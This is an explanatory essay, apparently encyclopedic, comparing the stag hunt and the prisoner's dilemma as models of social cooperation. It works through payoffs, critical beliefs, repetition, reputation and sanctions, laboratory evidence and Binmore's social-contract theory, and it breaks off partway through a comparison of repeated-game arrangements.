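# Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma: which game models social cooperation?

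## The two games and the case for the prisoner's dilemma

Economists, philosophers and political scientists use two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, to explain why people often fail to cooperate when they would all gain from it. A game is any situation in which what each person gets depends on others' choices as well as their own. In both games, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and they cannot make a binding agreement. The games differ in what a player gets by defecting against someone who cooperates, so they give rival explanations of why cooperation fails. In the prisoner's dilemma people defect because they do better by defecting, while in the stag hunt they defect because they doubt that the other player will cooperate.

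### The payoffs

Each player in either game has four possible payoffs. Both players get R, the reward, if they both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. These payoffs represent how much a player wants each outcome, whatever the reason.

In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

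| Prisoner's dilemma: a player's own payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R) | 1 (S) |
| **Defect** | 4 (T) | 2 (P) |

A player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore the dominant move, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Two players who both reason this way get 2 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Steven Kuhn points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) that this argument requires players to know only their own payoffs, not what the other player wants or how well the other reasons.

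In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag or a hare. One hunter alone can catch a hare, which is worth 3. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives each a share worth 4, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing.

| Stag hunt: a player's own payoff | The other cooperates (stag) | The other defects (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (hunt stag)** | 4 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Defect (hunt hare)** | 3 (T) | 3 (P) |

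In the stag hunt, neither move is dominant, because the better choice is to hunt whatever the other player hunts. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others', so nobody can gain by switching alone. The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, since under mutual cooperation either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because a hunter who deserts the stag drops from 4 to 3. But mutual defection is an equilibrium too, because a hunter who switches to stag alone drops from 3 to 0.

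So a hunter has to form a view of what the other will do, and it is possible to work out how confident that view must be. Let p be the probability that the other hunter cooperates. Cooperating then pays pR + (1−p)S on average, and defecting pays pT + (1−p)P. Cooperating does at least as well when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the critical belief, the lowest probability of the other hunter cooperating at which cooperating is worth it. With the numbers in the table, it is 3/(1 + 3), or 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is 70 percent likely to cooperate should therefore chase the hare, even though both hunters would prefer the stag.

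In the formula, P − S is what a hunter loses by trusting a partner who hunts hare (here 3), and R − T is what a hunter loses by mistrusting a partner who hunts stag (here 1). When the first loss is larger, the critical belief is above one half, so a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare should choose hare. Here stag would yield 2 on average, and hare a certain 3. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium risk dominant. In some stag hunts, the stag equilibrium is both better and risk dominant. If a hare were worth only 1, for example, the critical belief would fall to 1/4.

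The same calculation has no solution in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, defecting beats cooperating by 1 at every value of p, even when a player is certain the other will cooperate.

### Where the games came from

The stag hunt is much older than the prisoner's dilemma. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described it briefly in the *Discourse on Inequality*. Everyone hunting a deer knew that he had to keep to his post, but a man who saw a hare pass within reach would go after it without scruple. Rousseau did not say what a hare was worth, or how likely the hunt was to succeed if everyone stayed. The philosopher Brian Skyrms supplied those details in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, and the stag hunt payoffs above are his. Skyrms also found two examples of the game in David Hume. In the first, two men in a boat get nowhere unless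 both row, and the worst result for either is to row alone. In the second, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it.

The stag hunt is also called the assurance game, after a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen. The sociologist Heckathorn (1996) explained in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* that the game has this name because assurance that the other will cooperate is enough to make each player cooperate. Many writers, including Skyrms, use both names even when T is a little above P because a lone hare hunter does slightly better than two who compete for the same hares. The names still apply because R stays above T.

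The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a version with unequal payoffs a hundred times in a row for pennies. They wanted to know whether real players would settle on the Nash equilibrium when both would earn more by cooperating. Playing the equilibrium every round would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while cooperating every round would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that they actually earned 40 and 65 cents, well above equilibrium and well short of full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium theory. John Nash, whose theory it was, replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game,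 in which each can react to the other's earlier moves, so the result did not show how people would play a single round. Flood and Dresher published his comment but did not change their interpretation.

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, later made up the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The earliest known use of the name "prisoner's dilemma" in print is in a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, although writers often credit Tucker with the name.

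### A conflict that information cannot remove

People fail to cooperate for many reasons, including misunderstanding, lack of information and fear. Defenders of the prisoner's dilemma like it because it leaves these out and isolates the conflict between individual and common interest. Even if each player knew that the other firmly intended to cooperate, each would still do better by defecting, whereas in the stag hunt that knowledge would give both players reason to cooperate.

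In *Prisoners of Reason*, the political theorist Amadae (2015) imagines several prisoners who reason differently. One, the "assurance seeker", would stay silent if sure that the partner would too, and confesses only for fear of staying silent alone and getting the ten-year sentence. Another confesses because confession brings a shorter sentence whatever the partner does. Most game theorists accept only the second prisoner's reasoning as a solution to the prisoner's dilemma. The assurance seeker prefers joint silence to going free alone, as a stag hunter would, and so is playing a different game.

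Defenders can also argue that the structure turns up in ordinary dealings. Kuhn gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. If a cap of the wrong colour is worth 1, a cap of the right colour 2, both caps 3 and no cap 0, then keeping one's own cap is dominant, and both end up with the wrong colour. Adding 1 to each value gives the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table. On this view, any trade in which each side could take the goods and hold back the payment contains the same temptation, and a market needs some way of dealing with it before anyone can profit from exchange.

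### The worst case

In a later lecture, Skyrms used rowing boats to rank three problems of cooperation by difficulty. In the first, two men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each wants to row, whatever the other does. In the second, they sit side by side with one oar each. This is a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone sends the boat in circles. The third problem uses the first boat, but the men are very tired and no dinner is waiting. Both would rather be across the lake than camp where they are, but each prefers not to row, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, remarked that "everyone wants to crack the hardest problem", and that the easier two had received much less study.

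The philosopher Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, wrote that researchers following the political scientist Robert Axelrod chose the prisoner's dilemma because it offers "a worst case scenario for the evolution of cooperation". In the models Ernst had in mind, a large population pairs off to play, and moves that earn more become more common through imitation or inheritance. If the pairing is random, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, so defectors always earn more, and cooperation dies out if there are any defectors to begin with. An explanation of cooperation that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. Ernst's main example is assortment, the tendency of players to meet others who make the same move. Assortment can sustain cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and it also strongly favors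 cooperation in other games.

The worst-case argument holds for maintaining cooperation but can fail for starting it. When nearly everyone already hunts stag, a lone hare hunter gets 3 while the others get 4, so the stag hunt needs no special mechanism to sustain cooperation. But if a few cooperators appear in a population of defectors, and assortment lets them meet one another 60 percent of the time, the prisoner's dilemma is the easier game. There, the cooperators average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which beats the defectors' 2, so cooperation spreads. In the stag hunt, they average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, less than the hare hunters' 3, so cooperation doesn't spread. Cooperation is harder to start in the supposedly easier game here because a lone stag hunter loses so much.

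The inference also works in only one direction. A mechanism that fails in the prisoner's dilemma may do well in other games, so testing only on the prisoner's dilemma, the worst case, can rule out mechanisms that would help elsewhere. Ernst gives an example. Dividing a population into fairly isolated groups, with some migration between them, can favour cooperation in the stag hunt, but in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma a single defector who migrates into a cooperative group soon destroys its cooperation.

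### Large groups and free riders

Most of the cooperation that interests political theorists involves far more than two people, and the case for the prisoner's dilemma is strongest there. The standard model is the public goods game. Each of 100 people receives $10, which they may keep or put into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all 100, whether or not they contributed. A $10 contribution becomes $30, of which the contributor gets back 30 cents, so contributing costs that person a net $9.70 however many others contribute. Yet everyone ends with $30 if all contribute and only $10 if nobody does. As in the two-player table, defection is dominant, but when everyone defects, all are worse off than if they had cooperated.

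The dilemma depends on the size of the group. In a group of two under the same rules, each contributor would get back $15 from their own $10 contribution, so there would be no dilemma. In a group of four, the contributor gets back $7.50. As the group grows, the cost of contributing stays fixed while the contributor's share of the benefit shrinks towards zero. Millions of people share the benefit of clean air or national defence, so one person's contribution makes almost no difference to what that person receives. Someone who enjoys the good without contributing is a free rider, and a promise that everybody else will contribute gives the free rider no reason to do so.

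Some public goods problems are not prisoner's dilemmas. Kuhn discusses an election in which 25 voters all support a proposal that needs 13 votes to pass, but each would rather stay at home. A supporter who knows that exactly 12 others will vote does better by voting, so a turnout of 13 is an equilibrium, and so is a turnout of zero. A small group whose members can predict one another is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each would like the others to contribute instead. In a large electorate, no voter can know that exactly one more vote is needed. Each can reason that an extra vote is futile if few others vote and unnecessary if many do. With so little information, staying at home becomes dominant again. The free-riding argument is therefore strong where groups are large and nobody can tell whose contribution will decide the result.

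Theorists applied the prisoner's dilemma well beyond public goods. By Amadae's account, they used it first for the nuclear standoff, then for arms control by the end of the 1960s, and for bargaining in markets in the 1970s. They went on to use it for the social contract and the general case for government. Amadae criticizes this expansion, objecting that the standard analysis excludes promises and fair play as motives. Its defenders can answer that the payoffs may include such motives. But a player who dislikes breaking a promise enough to prefer mutual cooperation (R) to defecting against a cooperator (T) no longer has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so each application still depends on showing that the people concerned prefer to defect against cooperators.

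Supporters of the two games agree that mutual cooperation is better for everyone than mutual defection, and that the worst outcome is to cooperate alone. They disagree about whether T is greater than R in the situations that matter, and so about whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there. Skyrms, who wants the stag hunt at the centre of social contract theory, thinks it very often is, and the game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as a picture of social life. In Hume's example of the meadow, the answer can depend on how many neighbours share the work. If one of two neighbours stops digging, the work stops and his field stays wet, but if one of a thousand stops, the other 999 may well finish the job and drain his field without his help.

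## How repetition, reputation and norms turn one game into the other

People often deal with each other more than once. In his 2001 address, Skyrms used this fact to argue that many apparent prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts, and his 2004 book opens with a chapter drawn from the address.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would gain by it. Hobbes replied that a society would admit such a person only by mistake. Skyrms reads Hobbes as accepting the Foole's idea of rational choice but faulting him for thinking that he is playing a single round, when others will treat him according to what he does now. Hume made the same point about favours. He argued that I help someone I don't care for because I foresee that he will help me in return, hoping for more help from me.

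Skyrms turned this argument into a calculation. Two people play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and after each round there is a 0.6 chance that they play another. This chance is the continuation probability, written δ. Each player has only two strategies to choose from. Always Defect does what its name suggests, and Trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. On average the game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds, which here is 2.5, so 1.5 rounds follow the first. The expected totals are:

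- Trigger against Trigger: 3 in every round, or 3 × 2.5 = 7.5.
- Trigger against Always Defect: 1 in the first round and 2 in each later one, or 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.
- Always Defect against Trigger: 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, or 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7.
- Always Defect against Always Defect: 2 in every round, or 2 × 2.5 = 5.

| Repeated game, δ = 0.6: a player's own payoff | The other plays Trigger | The other plays Always Defect |
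|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always Defect** | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt. Trigger is the best reply to Trigger, since 7.5 is more than 7, and Always Defect is the best reply to Always Defect, since 5 is more than 4.

The critical belief is easy to find for any δ. Choosing Trigger costs a player exactly 1 in the first round whatever the other does, because the player gets 3 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 2. If the other also plays Trigger, it then brings 3 instead of 2 in every later round, and there are δ/(1−δ) of those on average. If the other plays Always Defect, it brings nothing extra. So if the other plays Trigger with probability p, choosing Trigger is worthwhile when

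p × δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1, or p ≥ (1−δ)/δ.

When δ is below 1/2, the right-hand side, which is the critical belief, is above 1, so no belief could justify cooperating and the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 1/2, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but only a player certain that the other will cooperate would do so. Above 2/3, the critical belief drops below 1/2 and cooperation becomes risk dominant. In Skyrms's example, a player must think it at least 2/3 likely that the other will play Trigger when δ is 0.6, but only 1/9 likely when δ is 0.9.

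Skyrms concluded that repetition "transformed" the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma into the problem of cooperation in the stag hunt, but did not solve it. Hobbes's reply works on the Foole only if the Foole believes that the people around him are not fools too. A very cautious player may still defect. John Rawls recommended choosing a social contract by its worst possible outcome, and that rule favors Always Defect, which never brings less than 5, over Trigger, which may bring only 4. Skyrms remarked that someone who chooses by Rawls's rule is therefore Hobbes's Foole.

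He had a more general reason for wanting the stag hunt at the centre of social contract theory. The state of nature has to be an equilibrium, because if people could leave it simply by each doing what was best for them, nobody would need a theory of how they do it. The social contract also has to be an equilibrium, or it would not last. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only the first of these equilibria.

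Cooperation can still be hard to establish in the repeated game. Suppose a large population pairs off at random to play it. At δ = 0.6, Trigger players earn more than defectors only if they make up over two-thirds of the population. Skyrms reviewed models in which players tend to move towards the strategy that earns more but occasionally change at random. Over the long run, such a population spends almost all its time at the risk dominant equilibrium, which is universal defection at δ = 0.6. Cooperation becomes risk dominant once δ exceeds 2/3. Skyrms hoped that letting players choose their partners would make cooperation more likely in the harder cases.

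### Reputation

In Hobbes's reply, the whole society, and not only his victim, punishes the Foole by shutting him out. Reputation therefore works like repetition, except that third parties do the punishing, which requires them to know what he did.

Suppose that players change partners every round, that everyone else cooperates except with known defectors, and that each new partner hears of an earlier defection with probability q. A player who always defects gets 4 in the first round. In later rounds, the defector gets 2 from partners who have heard and 4 from those who haven't, for an average of 4 − 2q. A player who always cooperates gets 3 every round. By the same calculation as before, always cooperating yields at least as high a total when q × δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.6, the news must reach at least five partners in six, and at δ = 0.9, at least five in nine.

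Third parties also need to know why someone defected. A player who defects against a known defector is helping to enforce cooperation. If later partners hear only that this player defected, they will punish an enforcer, and others may then punish those partners in turn.

In theory, a small group can sustain cooperation without any of this information if anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody, because defection then spreads until it reaches the person who began it. Experiments have been less encouraging. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016) describes one by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with payoffs equivalent to Skyrms's and δ = 0.9. When the same two people stayed together throughout a repeated game, about 70 percent of players with some experience cooperated in the first round. When partners changed every round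 and players knew only what had happened to them, cooperation fell to about the level expected in one-shot games.

Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari ran an experiment with groups of four in which some players saw everyone's moves without names and others saw who had made each move. By the last repeated game, players who saw the names cooperated significantly more. In the second round, 89 percent of them cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with somebody else in the first round, compared with 62 percent when the new partner had defected against somebody else and 40 percent when the partner had defected against them. So players did punish defection against others, though less readily than defection against themselves. Information also plays a large role in the theoretical models surveyed in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), where the scope for cooperation depends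 on who meets whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

### Norms and sanctions

A norm can change the game even if the players never meet again, provided that breaking it brings a penalty, such as a fine, other people's contempt or a bad conscience. If the penalty is f, in the same units as the payoffs, a defector who is penalized in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma gets f less. How this changes the game depends on which defectors the norm condemns.

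| One-shot game with a sanction: a player's own payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect, if the norm condemns only cheating a cooperator** | 4 − f | 2 |
| **Defect, if the norm condemns all defection** | 4 − f | 2 − f |

The first case is a norm against letting down a partner who does their share. If f is above 1, cheating a cooperator yields less than 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Two players who both defect don't break the norm, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt. Its critical belief is 1/f, so cooperation becomes risk dominant when f exceeds 2.

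A norm might instead condemn defection whatever the other player does, as a duty to pay tax might. Once the sanction f exceeds 1, cooperating is better against both a cooperator (3 against 4 − f) and a defector (1 against 2 − f), so cooperation is dominant and neither player needs to trust the other. A sanction of 1.5 would therefore make cooperation dominant under this second norm, while under the first each player would still need to be two-thirds sure that the other would cooperate.

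That is the same critical belief as in Skyrms's repeated game, because repetition acts as a sanction only on players who cheat a cooperator. A player who defects against Trigger loses 1 in each later round, or δ/(1−δ) in all, which is 1.5 when δ is 0.6, but loses nothing by defecting against Always Defect. Repetition therefore produces a stag hunt, in which players still need trust.

The second norm is harder to establish, though it looks better in theory. Where everyone defects, somebody has to punish the whole population, including people who defected only because they expected others to. Under either norm, if offenders go unpunished half the time, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

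### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

If repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, people in a repeated dilemma should cooperate more readily when the critical belief is low. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this with 266 students at New York University. The students played for money, and after each round a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. Students changed partners after each repeated game, and each played between 23 and 77 games. The experimenters fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R and δ between sessions to create six versions of the game.

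| δ | R | Critical belief | Students who opened by cooperating, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | none: always better to defect | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 85% |

Cooperation rises as the critical belief falls, with one small reversal, but this pattern took time to appear. Where defection was the only equilibrium, 29 percent cooperated in the first few games and under 6 percent did after more than a hundred rounds. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 percent. Where cooperation was risk dominant, the rate rose from 47 to 71 percent, although in three of those nine sessions it ended lower than it began.

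In all six versions, students were also more likely to cooperate with their next partner if their last one had opened by cooperating, by between 7 and 34 percentage points. A partner's opening move should have this effect in a stag hunt, but it had a small effect even in the version where defecting was always better, so changing beliefs about others can't be the whole explanation.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and over 157,000 choices. By the seventh repeated game, 49 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent where it was not. But where cooperation was an equilibrium without being risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms's example with δ = 0.6 is such a case. Turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt may therefore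 change behavior very little unless cooperating is fairly safe.

Lowering S, the sucker's payoff, raises the critical belief but doesn't affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium, because nobody receives S when both players cooperate. With Skyrms's payoffs and δ at 3/4, lowering S from 1 to −6 raises the critical belief from 1/3 to 4/5, while cooperation remains an equilibrium. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a session with payoffs equivalent to the ones with the lower S, and very few players cooperated. The players were evidently worried about cooperating alone, as stag hunters would be.

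Skyrms allowed only two strategies, but real players can invent any number, which makes many other outcomes possible. In the survey, though, three simple strategies made up the majority in 15 of 17 versions of the game: Always Defect, Trigger and tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. When these three meet one another, tit for tat earns exactly what Trigger earns, so Skyrms's model loses little by leaving it out. The model is less accurate when players can misread each other. Masaki Aoyagi and colleagues gave players a false report of their partner's move one time in ten. About as many people started by cooperating as when reports were always right, but they tended to wait for two or three reports of defection before they retaliated.

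Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, ran Skyrms's game with each payoff multiplied by nine and then reduced by seven, and with δ at 3/4. After 15 repeated games, half of the 60 players opened by cooperating, almost exactly the rate the researchers had predicted from earlier experiments. Because this rate was above the critical belief of 1/3, any player who knew it would have expected to earn more from Trigger than from Always Defect. The result suggests that many people don't cooperate even when cooperation is the better bet.

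If doubt about the other player keeps people from cooperating, reducing that doubt should raise cooperation. In *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens had one player move first in each round, so that the second mover saw the first mover's choice before deciding. This does not alter the conditions under which cooperation is an equilibrium, but it raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. The result fits the stag hunt well, but doubt cannot be the whole explanation. In *Cooperation to the Fullest Extent Possible*, players faced a modified dilemma in which cooperating involved no extra strategic risk, yet fewer than half of their choices were cooperative. The complexity of a repeated game is probably one reason.

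### Stag hunts in the laboratory

People might also fail to cooperate in these experiments because each round still contains a temptation to cheat. The one-shot stag hunt removes that temptation and leaves only the doubt about whether the other player will cooperate. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) combined eight earlier experiments on the one-shot game, with 970 subjects, and added one of their own.

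In the new experiment, players faced 16 stag hunts at once and played them 15 times, with a new partner each time. Two stag hunters always got 90 each and two hare hunters 60 each. The payoffs to a lone stag hunter (S) and to a partner who hunted hare instead (T) varied from game to game. By the last period, 97 percent hunted stag in the most favourable game, where S was 40 and T was 25, but only 9 percent did in the least favourable, where S was 10 and T was 85. The critical belief, which is how likely a partner must be to hunt stag before hunting stag has the higher expected payoff, was 0.24 in the first game and 0.91 in the second. So people often fail to cooperate even when nobody could gain by cheating a cooperator, and how often depends heavily on the payoffs.

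Risk dominance only roughly predicted whether players would hunt stag. Three of the earlier experiments used payoffs equivalent to those of Skyrms's hunters, with a critical belief of 3/4, and a little over half of the players were hunting stag by the eighth period. In the new experiment, in a game with a critical belief of 0.43, more than 90 percent of players hunted stag in one session but fewer than 20 percent did in another. Players' choices also depended on whether they faced other games. In a game with a critical belief of 0.62, stag hunting fell to 20 percent when players faced it alongside the other 15 games, but rose to a high level when they played only that game.

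The failures seem to come from players' uncertainty about one another, not from a dislike of gambling. Dal Bó and colleagues paid some players in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk, and those players behaved much like the rest.

The same people may be willing to take this chance in both games. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that subjects who hunted stag in a simple stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. Earlier researchers had had little success finding personal characteristics that predict who cooperates. The link is a correlation, but we would expect it if cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma involves much the same risk as hunting stag.

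## Binmore's view: a repeated game with many equilibria

Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt when players have only two strategies, but it has far more equilibria than a stag hunt if they can respond to past moves in any way. Ken Binmore built a theory of society on that fact in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (*Playing Fair*, 1994, and *Just Playing*, 1998). He condensed it in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), a lecture he had given to the British Academy the year before. He thinks people play one enormous repeated game, and that their main problem is to settle on one of its many equilibria.

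### Why defection is no paradox

Binmore says a whole generation of scholars mistook the prisoner's dilemma for the essence of human cooperation. They thought it paradoxical that rational players do so badly, and tried to prove that cooperating is rational. Binmore compares this to puzzling over why strong swimmers drown when thrown into a lake with their feet in concrete. The game leaves out the conditions that make cooperation rational, such as a future in which the other player can respond. He argues that we would not have evolved as social animals if human life had been a prisoner's dilemma.

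His other argument is about what payoffs mean. Economists infer what people prefer from what they choose, so T > R means that the player would defect on learning that the other had cooperated, and P > S means that the player would also defect on learning that the other had defected. A player with these payoffs therefore defects by definition. Binmore accepts that this is a tautology but replies that 2 + 2 = 4 is one too.

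The argument about payoffs settles what people do in a prisoner's dilemma, but not how often they face one. Binmore's case against the prisoner's dilemma as a model of social cooperation therefore depends on his claim that most dealings between people are part of a repeated game.

### The game of life and the folk theorem

Binmore calls this longer game the "game of life". It covers all of people's repeated dealings with one another. As Ślepowroński explains in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, its only rules are ones that nobody can break, such as the laws of physics and biology and the limits of current technology. Human laws don't count as rules of the game, because people can break them. Police officers and judges are players too, and Binmore thinks they will not keep doing their duty for long if it conflicts with their incentives.

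Nobody outside the game can enforce agreements, so only an equilibrium can last. Binmore therefore defines a social contract as the shared understandings that let people coordinate on one equilibrium of the game of life. *The evolution of fairness norms* (Seabright 2006) quotes a passage from the two volumes in which duty consists in "never deviating from the equilibrium path specified by the social contract".

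The folk theorem, which several game theorists worked out independently in the early 1950s, describes how many such equilibria there are. It uses the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who makes the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is 2, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well. By the theorem, sufficiently patient players in a game with no last round can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff on average.

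The proof is short. Everyone follows the chosen pattern as long as everyone else does. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for ever. Suppose that the pattern gives a player v in every round, that the minimax payoff is m, and that the player could gain at most g by departing from the pattern once. On average δ/(1−δ) rounds follow, so departing doesn't pay if

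g ≤ (v − m) × δ/(1−δ).

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side grows without limit, so the condition holds for any v above m once δ is close enough to 1. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, v is 3, m is 2 and g is 1, so δ must be at least 1/2, as in Skyrms's version. Patterns that vary from round to round need a longer calculation, but the reasoning is the same.

Skyrms (2022) notes in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future* that James Friedman's 1971 version of the theorem also covers a series of different games, provided that the later punishment always outweighs the temptation. This matters for Binmore because neighbours who drain a meadow together one month may share a harvest the next.

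Some real markets punish cheating forever, as in the proof. Diamond traders in Antwerp hand each other stones to examine without a written contract, and permanently exclude anyone they suspect of cheating. Binmore thinks that much milder penalties sustain most social life, such as a slightly gruffer greeting, which neither side may consciously notice.

### Fairness as a way of choosing

The stag hunt is only Binmore's first example of equilibrium selection. In his version, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If the players choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3, which makes the critical belief 2/3. Both players agree that the stag equilibrium is better. But in the game of life, many equilibria are efficient, meaning that nobody can get more unless somebody else gets less, and people disagree about which one they want.

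Ślepowroński illustrates this with an example of Binmore's in which Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they miss each other, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Eight of the ten places are equilibria, and moving from any of these to another makes one of them better off and the other worse off. Here are three of the eight:

| Meeting place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Why they might choose it |
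|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 28 | 26 | They gain equally from meeting (24 each) |
| **7** | 34 | 22 | Rational bargainers with equal power would agree on it, according to a theory of Nash's |
| **8** | 40 | 18 | It has the largest total (58) |

Binmore thinks people solve such problems with fairness norms. When they share a popular dish or decide whose turn it is to wash up, they act as if they had asked what they would agree to if they didn't know which of them they would be. Rawls called this imagined standpoint the original position and used it to judge the institutions of a whole society. Binmore uses it to describe how people already settle small everyday matters, mostly without thinking.

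Binmore traces the habit of imagining being the other person to food-sharing. A vampire bat dies if it fails to find blood for several nights, and bats feed hungry roostmates that have fed them before, even unrelated ones. Human foragers could have insured one another against hunger in the same way. Someone making such a bargain doesn't know who will turn out to be lucky, and he thinks it is a fairly small step from there to imagining being the other person.

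Binmore argues that if nobody outside the game enforces the bargain, each person's gain should be proportional to a weight that their culture gives them. With equal weights, Adam and Eve would meet at place 6. With an outside enforcer, they would maximize the weighted total and meet at place 8. Because the weights reflect who has power in a society, fairness in this theory balances power rather than replacing it.

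In a comment printed with the lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubted that people do anything so elaborate. His example was drivers at a crossroads, who let whoever arrived first go first because they have learned to expect it of one another. The rule probably spread because it is simple and easy to apply in new situations. Binmore agreed that norms usually develop gradually through culture, but maintained that fairness norms have this special structure. Sugden's example counts against Binmore's account of how people choose an equilibrium, but it supports Binmore's claim that they are choosing among equilibria, since drivers could have settled on a different rule.

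### Many stags to hunt

Abram Demski reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of fairness in the LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*. Demski agrees with Skyrms that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts, because of repetition, reputation or enforceable contracts. But there are usually several ways to cooperate, each better for some people than for others, so people also have to agree on which one to use.

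In Demski's example, Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together at one of two pubs, but Alice prefers the Xavier and Bob prefers the Yggdrasil.

| Payoffs to Alice, Bob | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to the Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice goes to the Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Meeting at either pub is an efficient equilibrium, and neither friend has reason to distrust the other. They may still miss each other if each goes to their own favourite or each politely goes to the other's.

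The repeated prisoner's dilemma presents the same difficulty. Suppose Alice cooperates only two-thirds of the time, expects Bob to cooperate always, and will defect forever if he doesn't. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 (Demski's payoffs plus 1), Alice averages 3⅓ and Bob 2⅓. Bob would prefer equal cooperation, which would give him 3, but accepting Alice's terms is still better for him than permanent mutual defection, which would give him 2. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that Alice defects in every third round and that any departure leads to permanent defection.

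| Arrangement | Alice's average | Bob's average | Lowest δ at which it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bob always cooperates, Alice two-thirds of the time | 3⅓ | 2⅓ | about 0.83 |
| Both cooperate only in every tenth round | 2.1 | 2.1 | about 0.93 |
| Both always defect | 2 | 2 | any |

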